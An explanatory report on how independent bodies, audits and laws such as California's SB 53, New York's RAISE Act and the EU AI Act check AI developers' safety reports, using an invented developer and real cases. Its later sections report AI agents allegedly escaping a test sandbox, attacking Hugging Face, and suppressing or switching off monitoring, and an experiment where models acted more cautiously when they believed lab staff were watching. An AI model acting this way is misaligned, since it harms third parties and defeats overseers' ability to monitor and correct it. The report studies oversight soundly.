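# Independent oversight bodies and levels of proof for checking AI developers' reports

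## What would an independent oversight body check?

An independent AI oversight body is an organisation, separate from AI developers (the companies that train and release advanced models), that keeps records of those models, audits what developers say about them, or supervises the auditors. It works from what developers report about themselves. A developer usually publishes a safety report with each major release, describing what the model can do, how it was tested, what risks turned up and how the developer contains them. Developers mostly call this report a system card, and some also publish risk reports.

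Users, insurers, investors and policymakers all rely on AI developers' reports, directly or through someone who has read them, but few of them can check the contents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with authors from more than twenty organisations, points out that many important details are confidential and often should stay so. A full account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would be most useful to people trying to build one, and developers already withhold such details. A developer can also use a risky system only inside the company, where customers never encounter it.

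An oversight body could not check much just by opening a developer's files, because reading them takes expertise. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's experience, an auditor with a million documents is no better off than an auditor with none, and auditors mainly need to talk to the staff.

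Checking a developer's reports also depends on access to the model itself. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers at the end of 2025 could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. With only that access, they can't tell whether the developer's paperwork describes the model they are testing. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) notes that even when the testing software is open to everyone, no outsider can confirm that the system tested is the one in use, or that the test transcript is complete.

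### A specimen report

Take an invented developer, Harrow, which releases a model called Harrow-3 on 30 June. Its safety report runs to many pages, but three claims carry most of the weight:

- (a) The model that Harrow has released is the model that Harrow tested.
- (b) Harrow-3 scored 31 per cent on the Network Intrusion Test (also invented), below the 50 per cent at which Harrow's own policy treats a model as dangerous.
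- (c) Harrow trained no other large model between 1 January and 30 June.

To check claim (a), an oversight body needs evidence that the system that was tested is the same one now serving customers, such as matching digital fingerprints. Claim (b) is a measurement, so the body needs the full record of the test and preferably the chance to run it again. Claim (c) is a negative that no document about Harrow-3 can establish, so the body needs an account of everything Harrow's computer chips did in those six months.

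Proof of one claim is not evidence for the other two. Harrow might report the score honestly but release a different version of the model. Or it might release exactly the model it tested while running a larger, untested model on its own machines.

### Claims, evaluations and audits

Here, a claim means a statement precise enough to be false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true. Its examples of what developers say range from a promise to follow stated rules on data use, which an outsider could test, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which hardly anyone could test. "Harrow-3 is safe" is similarly hard to test until somebody specifies for whom, in what use and by what measure.

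"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) defines verification in terms of likelihood. Formal verification, by contrast, seeks a proof that a technical statement holds with certainty, given certain assumptions. Most claims about AI development will never be proved that way. For those, the paper borrows a method from nuclear and aviation safety called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The claim is the assertion, the evidence is the material that supports it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them, which the method requires people to write down. For Harrow's score, the evidence might be the test logs. The argument would be that the logs are genuine, that the testers gave the model a fair chance to show what it could do, and that the test measures the ability that makes a model dangerous. A reader who sees only "31 per cent" can't tell which of those steps is weak.

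*Frontier AI Auditing* defines evaluation as measuring or characterising some property of a model or the company behind it, and verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true. Running the intrusion test on Harrow-3 is an evaluation, while establishing that Harrow obtained 31 per cent is verification. An audit can involve both. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, and reports whether the information is accurate and whether the organisation meets the relevant standards. An auditor is an outside party who checks a developer's claims against evidence, some of it non-public, and signs an opinion.

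The reference to standards matters because a company can make claims so weak that they are bound to be true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer announcing that it thought about safety before release. If Harrow had set its danger threshold at 95 per cent, claim (b) would still be correct, but readers would learn nothing from it. Someone therefore has to check whether the threshold makes sense, as well as confirm the score.

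A correct score also does not guarantee that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Krywko reports an experiment from August 2026 in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, kept the tasks fixed and changed only whom the model believed it was dealing with. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were dealing with an employee of an AI laboratory. An auditor could therefore verify every figure in Harrow's logs and still learn mainly how Harrow-3 behaves when it believes it is dealing with its developer.

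Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover much more than a single model. They propose four areas of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of the company's models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong, and found that it covered every case except those without very significant harm and those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. Within each area, they would have auditors examine the software, the computing hardware and the way the company makes decisions, because checking one component can miss problems in the wider organisation.

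### Error, omission and falsification

Suppose the true score on the intrusion test was 61 per cent, but an employee reported 31. This was an error if the employee mistyped the score, and falsification if they knew the result and wrote 31 anyway. Falsification means knowingly reporting what is untrue, or arranging true statements so that they mislead. If Harrow ran the test six times, scored between 31 and 61 per cent, and published only the lowest result, every statement in its report would be accurate, but the reporting would be selective. If Harrow did this in order to mislead, it would also be falsification.

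Omissions are harder to judge from outside. Harrow may leave out a result because a clerk lost it, because publishing it would help criminals, or because it was embarrassing, and a reader of the report can't tell which.

US rules on publicly funded health research draw similar lines, and people have applied them to real disputes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Falsification* (2024) defines falsification to include "changing or omitting data or results" so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity, the agency responsible for these rules, explains in *Honest Error* (2025) how investigators can tell a mistake from a deception. They should find out whether the problem occurred once or forms a pattern, whether the supposed mistake is scientifically plausible, and whether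 the researcher took reasonable steps to correct it. Where there are many allegations, they can also check whether most of the errors favoured the researcher's hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to Harrow. Careless mistakes should sometimes make a model look less safe, so a safety report in which every mistake makes it look safer deserves a closer look.

These rules do not govern AI companies as such, and the law on false safety reports is a separate matter. But the evidence an auditor needs still depends on the distinction. Recalculating the score from Harrow's own logs will expose an arithmetic error, but not whether Harrow invented the logs. Brundage and colleagues base their audit grades partly on this difference, reserving the highest for audits that could rule out serious deception.

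Correctness and completeness are also easy to confuse. A report is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer had to report. Accountants test for the two separately. Thomson Reuters' *Audit assertions explained* lists one assertion that the balances and transactions in the accounts really exist or occurred, and another that the accounts are comprehensive. An auditor tests existence by picking an entry in the books and looking for the thing it records, but to test completeness, the auditor has to start outside the books and look for things that have no entry.

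Harrow's first two claims are mostly matters of correctness. The third, that it trained no other large model, is a matter of completeness. It is much the hardest to check, because an auditor who reads only what Harrow hands over will never find a model Harrow left out. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem" and treat it as the core difficulty of audits at high levels of assurance.

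### The chain of checking

Harrow, the AI developer, writes the safety report. An auditor with access to Harrow's files and staff tests the claims and signs an opinion. Another organisation sets rules for auditors, inspects their work and can bar those that do poor work. The public reads the opinion, perhaps with a shortened account of the evidence. An oversight body could do the auditing itself or supervise private firms that do it.

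Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace, and that private auditing also keeps one institution from gathering too much power over AI. They also distrust a purely private market, and want government to set minimum standards and punish negligent or misleading audits. Their model for the supervisor is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US non-profit corporation created under a 2002 law to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. California's legislature has moved in the same direction with SB 813. Under the bill, the state would certify the organisations that test advanced models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

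Less information is available at each step. The auditor sees the logs, the supervisor sees how the auditor handled them, and the public sees only a conclusion. The public therefore has to trust an auditor and a supervisor it has never met, which is better than trusting Harrow alone only if both are competent and have reason to be honest. The public may also read more into the conclusion than the auditor meant. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud, but the auditor promised something more modest.

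### How the idea developed

The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. By then more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI, but outsiders had little way to tell whether any of them followed their principles. The report's 59 authors, some of them employees of AI companies, compared the situation with air travel, where passengers board an aircraft because of the norms, laws and institutions around it, not because the manufacturer advertises its commitment to safety. They made ten recommendations covering institutions, software and hardware. The first was a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. They thought the audits might be done by a body with government-backed powers, several government agencies, private experts, or a company's own staff with some results made public. Another recommendation was for a laboratory to measure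 in great detail the computing power used for a single project, an early step towards the kind of evidence that claim (c) would need.

They also cautioned that "not all important claims admit verification," and that even a perfect ability to check claims would not make developers behave responsibly without government agencies and standards bodies to align their incentives with the public interest. An oversight body could confirm all three of Harrow's claims without taking a position on whether Harrow should have built the model.

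A shorter version, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), appeared in *Science*. It describes an auditor who gains access to restricted information and then either vouches for a company's claims or releases the information in anonymous or aggregated form. The paper sets two conditions: people must be able to trust the auditors, and failing an audit must have real consequences.

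NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) described a chain of accountability in which developers supply information for independent evaluation, and evaluation provides the basis for consequences such as legal liability or regulation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had asked for comments in April 2023 and received more than 1,400. The report recommended mandatory independent evaluation for some high-risk systems and suggested that government might keep registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits. A companion chapter, *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), put the burden on those who release AI systems to prove that the systems perform as claimed. The agency's head, Alan Davidson, likened the plan to financial auditing and warned that a working system, with a trained workforce of auditors, could take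 years, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*.

In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the policy analyst Hodan Omaar immediately objected that American businesses should spend their money on AI developers and engineers rather than on "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. Several commenters to NTIA argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compulsory licensing but start-ups could not. Both objections concern the cost of checking, and neither provides another way for a reader of Harrow's report to find out whether it is true.

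The federal effort lost much of its basis when the government rescinded the executive order on AI that NTIA's work had supported, and the states took the lead. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that under this approach the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies say. A 2025 California law, SB 53, put the approach into practice, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law is strong on disclosure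 and weak on verification, and quoted the California experts' own warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". Those experts had pointed to the tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

By September 2026 the developers were asking for outside checks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams. Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving outside evaluators more work, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported many doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Krywko found the same month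 that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

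## Have developers misreported, and what does the law say about false reports?

California's SB 53, which is built on "trust but verify", has applied since the start of 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

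A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risks of running a model internally. The company must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model. A smaller frontier developer's report contains mostly basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card.

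A single incident counts as "catastrophic" here only if the model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can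 count even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless misstatement can still be a violation.

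The Harrow employee who mistyped 61 per cent as 31 acted in good faith, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable for Harrow to publish such an important figure without checking it. If Harrow instead published only the lowest of its six scores, the case would depend on whether the report was "misleading". The ban might not cover Harrow's claim to have trained no other large model, since that isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk.

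Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so SB 53 itself sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that lies. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators added the good-faith exception late and, at the same stage, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million.

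In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but less for safety reports, which large developers have to publish. A developer can redact trade secrets and dangerous details from a report, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with the power to demand the full version could then compare it with the published one.

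New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force, so no developer can have violated it. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The basic transparency report has the same contents as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also file a statement of who they are with the state's Department of Financial Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

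New York's ban on false statements changed during negotiations. The National Law Review summarised an earlier version, which applied only to developers that misled people "knowingly" but covered "omissions" as well as statements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended ban covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. With "knowingly" gone, the state need not show what anyone at the company knew, which should make a case easier to win. But removing "omissions" may make it harder to pursue a developer that left something out, unless the omission makes the rest of the report misleading.

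Under the RAISE Act, New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amendments to the act cut those limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order a company to stop violating the act, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which was published before the amendments became final.

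The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request from the Commission. Under the act's timetable, this power began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 99, false or incomplete answers to national authorities can bring fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, with the higher figure applying to large companies.

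The word "incomplete" makes an omission punishable in its own right. But these two rules on information apply only to a company's answers to a regulator's questions. The Commission could fine a company for a misleading sentence in a public system card only if the sentence broke another part of the act.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors the AI industry, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

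In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards included a tier in any category.

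OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It argued that the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements. The assessments had substance, since OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in the older policy. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI's answer doesn't resolve the complaint for that category.

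The accusation comes from a watchdog and is not a court finding. If it is right, OpenAI broke a promise and may also have omitted information. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the system cards, the question is whether its published summaries met the law's requirements. A reader of the system cards can't tell which happened. Neither would be falsification without evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead.

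Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that companies choose the rules in their own frameworks and only have to follow them. This makes a breach unusually easy for outsiders to look for, since they can compare two public documents, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less next time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over much more serious events. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 agents carried out some 17,600 actions over about two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report based on the court filing.

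California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public several misleading assurances. OpenAI allegedly said that it ran its experimental testing "under strict control and with constant oversight", that it had robust monitoring of its models, and that its research environments, or sandboxes, were secure enough to keep the models from doing damage outside. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents had been escaping and misusing other people's systems for weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Headwaters Wire adds the allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

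These are allegations of false statements. If a company advertises constant oversight and then learns from the victim that its agents have attacked someone, the statement looks hard to defend. But "ignored or missed" leaves open whether staff saw the signs and knowingly misled the public by letting the assurances stand, or missed the signs and repeated something untrue that they believed.

Bonta may not need to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, rather than SB 53's penalty clause. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend it to. If California wins, it will therefore have established that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, but not necessarily that OpenAI falsified anything.

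The suit also concerns what OpenAI left out. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have discovered some of the others after its last public count, or counted differently for investigators and the public. It may also have had no duty to report most of them. Under SB 53, a loss of control that injures nobody does not by itself count as a critical safety incident, and even the reports the law requires go to the state confidentially. Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The OpenAI incidents support that argument, because many of them may fall outside the reporting rules.

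The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This would be a second omission, arguably worse than the first because this time the state had asked for the information.

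OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" since July. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals, and that it would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General's office. The passages Boone quotes are mostly about what OpenAI did after the attack, and they don't defend the earlier assurances or explain the difference between 80 and 27.

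OpenAI has still disclosed a good deal. According to Xinhua, the company acknowledged in a 26 August report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta's complaint cites the October disclosure against OpenAI, according to Boone. Other developers will have noticed that an honest report of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit. Vinyas (2026) writes in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a reader's summary of the complaint, that if OpenAI really did stonewall investigators, it is hard to believe that its public statements about transparency were in good faith.

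No court has yet tested any of this. The complaint makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

### Choosing which score to publish

The best-documented case of selective reporting involves popularity scores, not safety tests. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

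Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Each measured score is the version's true quality plus some luck in the voting. If 27 versions are equally good and luck follows a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true quality. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the company gains about 20 points without having a better model.

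LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed parts of the analysis. It replied that any company could submit models for testing, and that one company submitting more did not make the ranking unfair to another. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. These objections have some merit, since Meta's versions were not identical, and trying several and releasing the best is ordinary product development. The luck in the winner's score also averages out as it collects new votes under its public name, provided the company releases the version that won.

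Meta advertised second place on LMArena's leaderboard for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the ranking, as Meta disclosed in small print. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its rules. Meta denied having trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

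This is a selective result, and LeCun's remark suggests that at least some of the selection was deliberate. The first kind of claim in Harrow's report, that the released model is the tested model, was also false here. But Maverick's popularity ranking was not part of a safety report, and nobody's safety depended on it.

In a safety report, a developer may be tempted to give only its lowest score. Suppose Harrow-3 averages 46 per cent on the intrusion test, just under Harrow's danger threshold of 50, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If Harrow runs the test six times, the lowest score will average about 31 per cent, which looks comfortably safe. LMArena's new rules do not address this. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its results, but does not specifically require it to say how many times it ran each test.

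### Does misreporting pay?

Nobody has yet proved, in court or before a regulator, that an AI developer deliberately falsified a safety report. But very few outsiders have had the access they would need to prove it, so the lack of proof is less reassuring than it sounds.

For a company that cares only about money, misreporting pays when the gain is larger than the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty:

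G > p × F

Suppose a false score lets Harrow release its model a month earlier, the month is worth $50 million, and the chance of punishment is 10 per cent. Those two numbers are illustrative, but SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is real. The expected penalty is then $100,000, and the gain is 500 times as large. Even if punishment were certain, the gain would exceed the penalty.

The table shows how likely punishment would have to be to make the same lie unprofitable for Harrow, assuming a turnover of $5 billion.

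| Maximum penalty | Cost to Harrow | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Pays even at 100 per cent |
| RAISE Act, a later violation | $3 million | Pays even at 100 per cent |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million | Pays even at 100 per cent |
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | $150 million | 33 per cent |

The American penalties apply to each violation, so the total depends heavily on how many violations a court counts. At a 10 per cent chance of punishment, Harrow would need to face 500 violations of SB 53 before the expected penalty outweighed its gain from misreporting. A court is unlikely to count a single false score in a single report as 500 violations. California's Unfair Competition Law has a smaller penalty, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of OpenAI's 80 incidents once against each of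 the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count many more violations when a company has misled many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a 2022 case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 a violation.

Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. But a company has to surrender its profits only if it loses in court. If Harrow has a 10 per cent chance of being punished, its expected profit is still $44.9 million, even after accounting for the possible loss of its $50 million and the fine.

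The sum leaves out other losses. Customers might leave, employees might resign, and a court might order the company to change how it works. At a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the fine and these losses together would have to reach $500 million to cancel Harrow's gain. They might reach that amount for a company whose customers care a lot about safety.

The chance of punishment is also smaller than the chance of discovery, because after someone finds the false score, the Attorney General still has to decide to sue and the state has to win. If the chances of these three steps are 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, as in the example. An oversight body that made discovery almost certain would roughly double the chance of punishment, and better evidence would probably make a lawsuit and a win more likely too. If each step had a 90 per cent chance, the chance of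 punishment would be about 73 per cent, and the losses needed to deter Harrow would fall from $500 million to about $69 million. That is still far more than the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one false statement.

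## Who would do the checking under current laws and proposals?

No American law yet requires AI developers to give independent auditors access. Illinois will be the first state to require it, in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors before then, and a bill in Congress would create a licensed profession of AI verifiers.

All of these auditors would count as independent, but their positions would differ a lot depending on who appoints them, who pays them, what they have a right to see, who reads the full report, and what happens to a developer that does badly. If Harrow picks and pays its own auditor and is the only one to read the full report, the auditor is closer to a consultant than to an inspector, even if it is honest.

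### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier models when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's SB 53, but the audit clause is new. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and reports.

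The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety, but doesn't need a licence or a state official's approval.

An auditor has a right to see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the act. Harrow could still make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model. That could be a serious gap if Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, is right that auditors mainly need to talk to people.

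The audit at least partly covers whether a safety report is true, because the section that the auditor checks bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Harrow reports 31 per cent on its intrusion test when the true score was 61, the auditor has to treat the figure as a possible breach, rather than check only whether Harrow followed its own procedures. But the act doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. It calls for audits in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and Krywko found in September that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. One auditor might rerun the test while another only reads Harrow's summary of it, and both could say they had followed best practice.

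Under the Illinois act, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also get the redacted copy, and if they ask to see the report, they see it with redactions. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. The audit clause doesn't require the developer to give the state an unredacted copy. However, the act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

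A bad report has no automatic consequence. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to have the audit done, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

Critics raised two objections to the audit clause while the bill was in committee. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added the requirements on competence and the contents of the audit. A week later Ninia Linero, speaking for the trade group TechNet, still objected that the state would make private parties reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety. The amendments mostly answered Curran's objection but did less to address Linero's, because a framework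 can require judgments such as whether a safeguard is adequate, and an auditor has to judge whether the developer made them properly.

### The White House accord

The companies' promise to the White House will take effect much sooner, but it is also much looser. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

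- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are fixed.

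The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

There were no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies. SpaceX was by then listed in place of xAI. The White House said afterwards that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

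A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The minimum standards come a month later, so an auditor hired on time may not know at first which standards to apply. The report goes to the company's own board. A board committee can be a check on management if its members are independent, since directors, unlike an outside auditor, can dismiss a chief executive. But investors, customers and the state would learn only what the company chose to tell them.

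The accord covers some things that Illinois leaves out. It deals directly with models that gain access to other people's systems in ways their developers did not intend, even if nobody is killed or hurt. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents in the months before they signed it.

### Europe

The European Union relies on a voluntary code backed by a regulator with strong powers. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must take the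 extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer picks the evaluators here too. It must give them adequate access, which can include a version of the model with few of its safeguards, and it passes their reports to the European Commission's AI Office as far as confidentiality allows. Exempting a developer that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none is sensible while there are few of them, but it also gives the developer a reason not to search very hard.

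Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on evaluators the developer chose. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code. It can use this power when the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is the closest arrangement already in law to a public inspectorate, but it does not require routine annual audits, so most models may never be evaluated this way.

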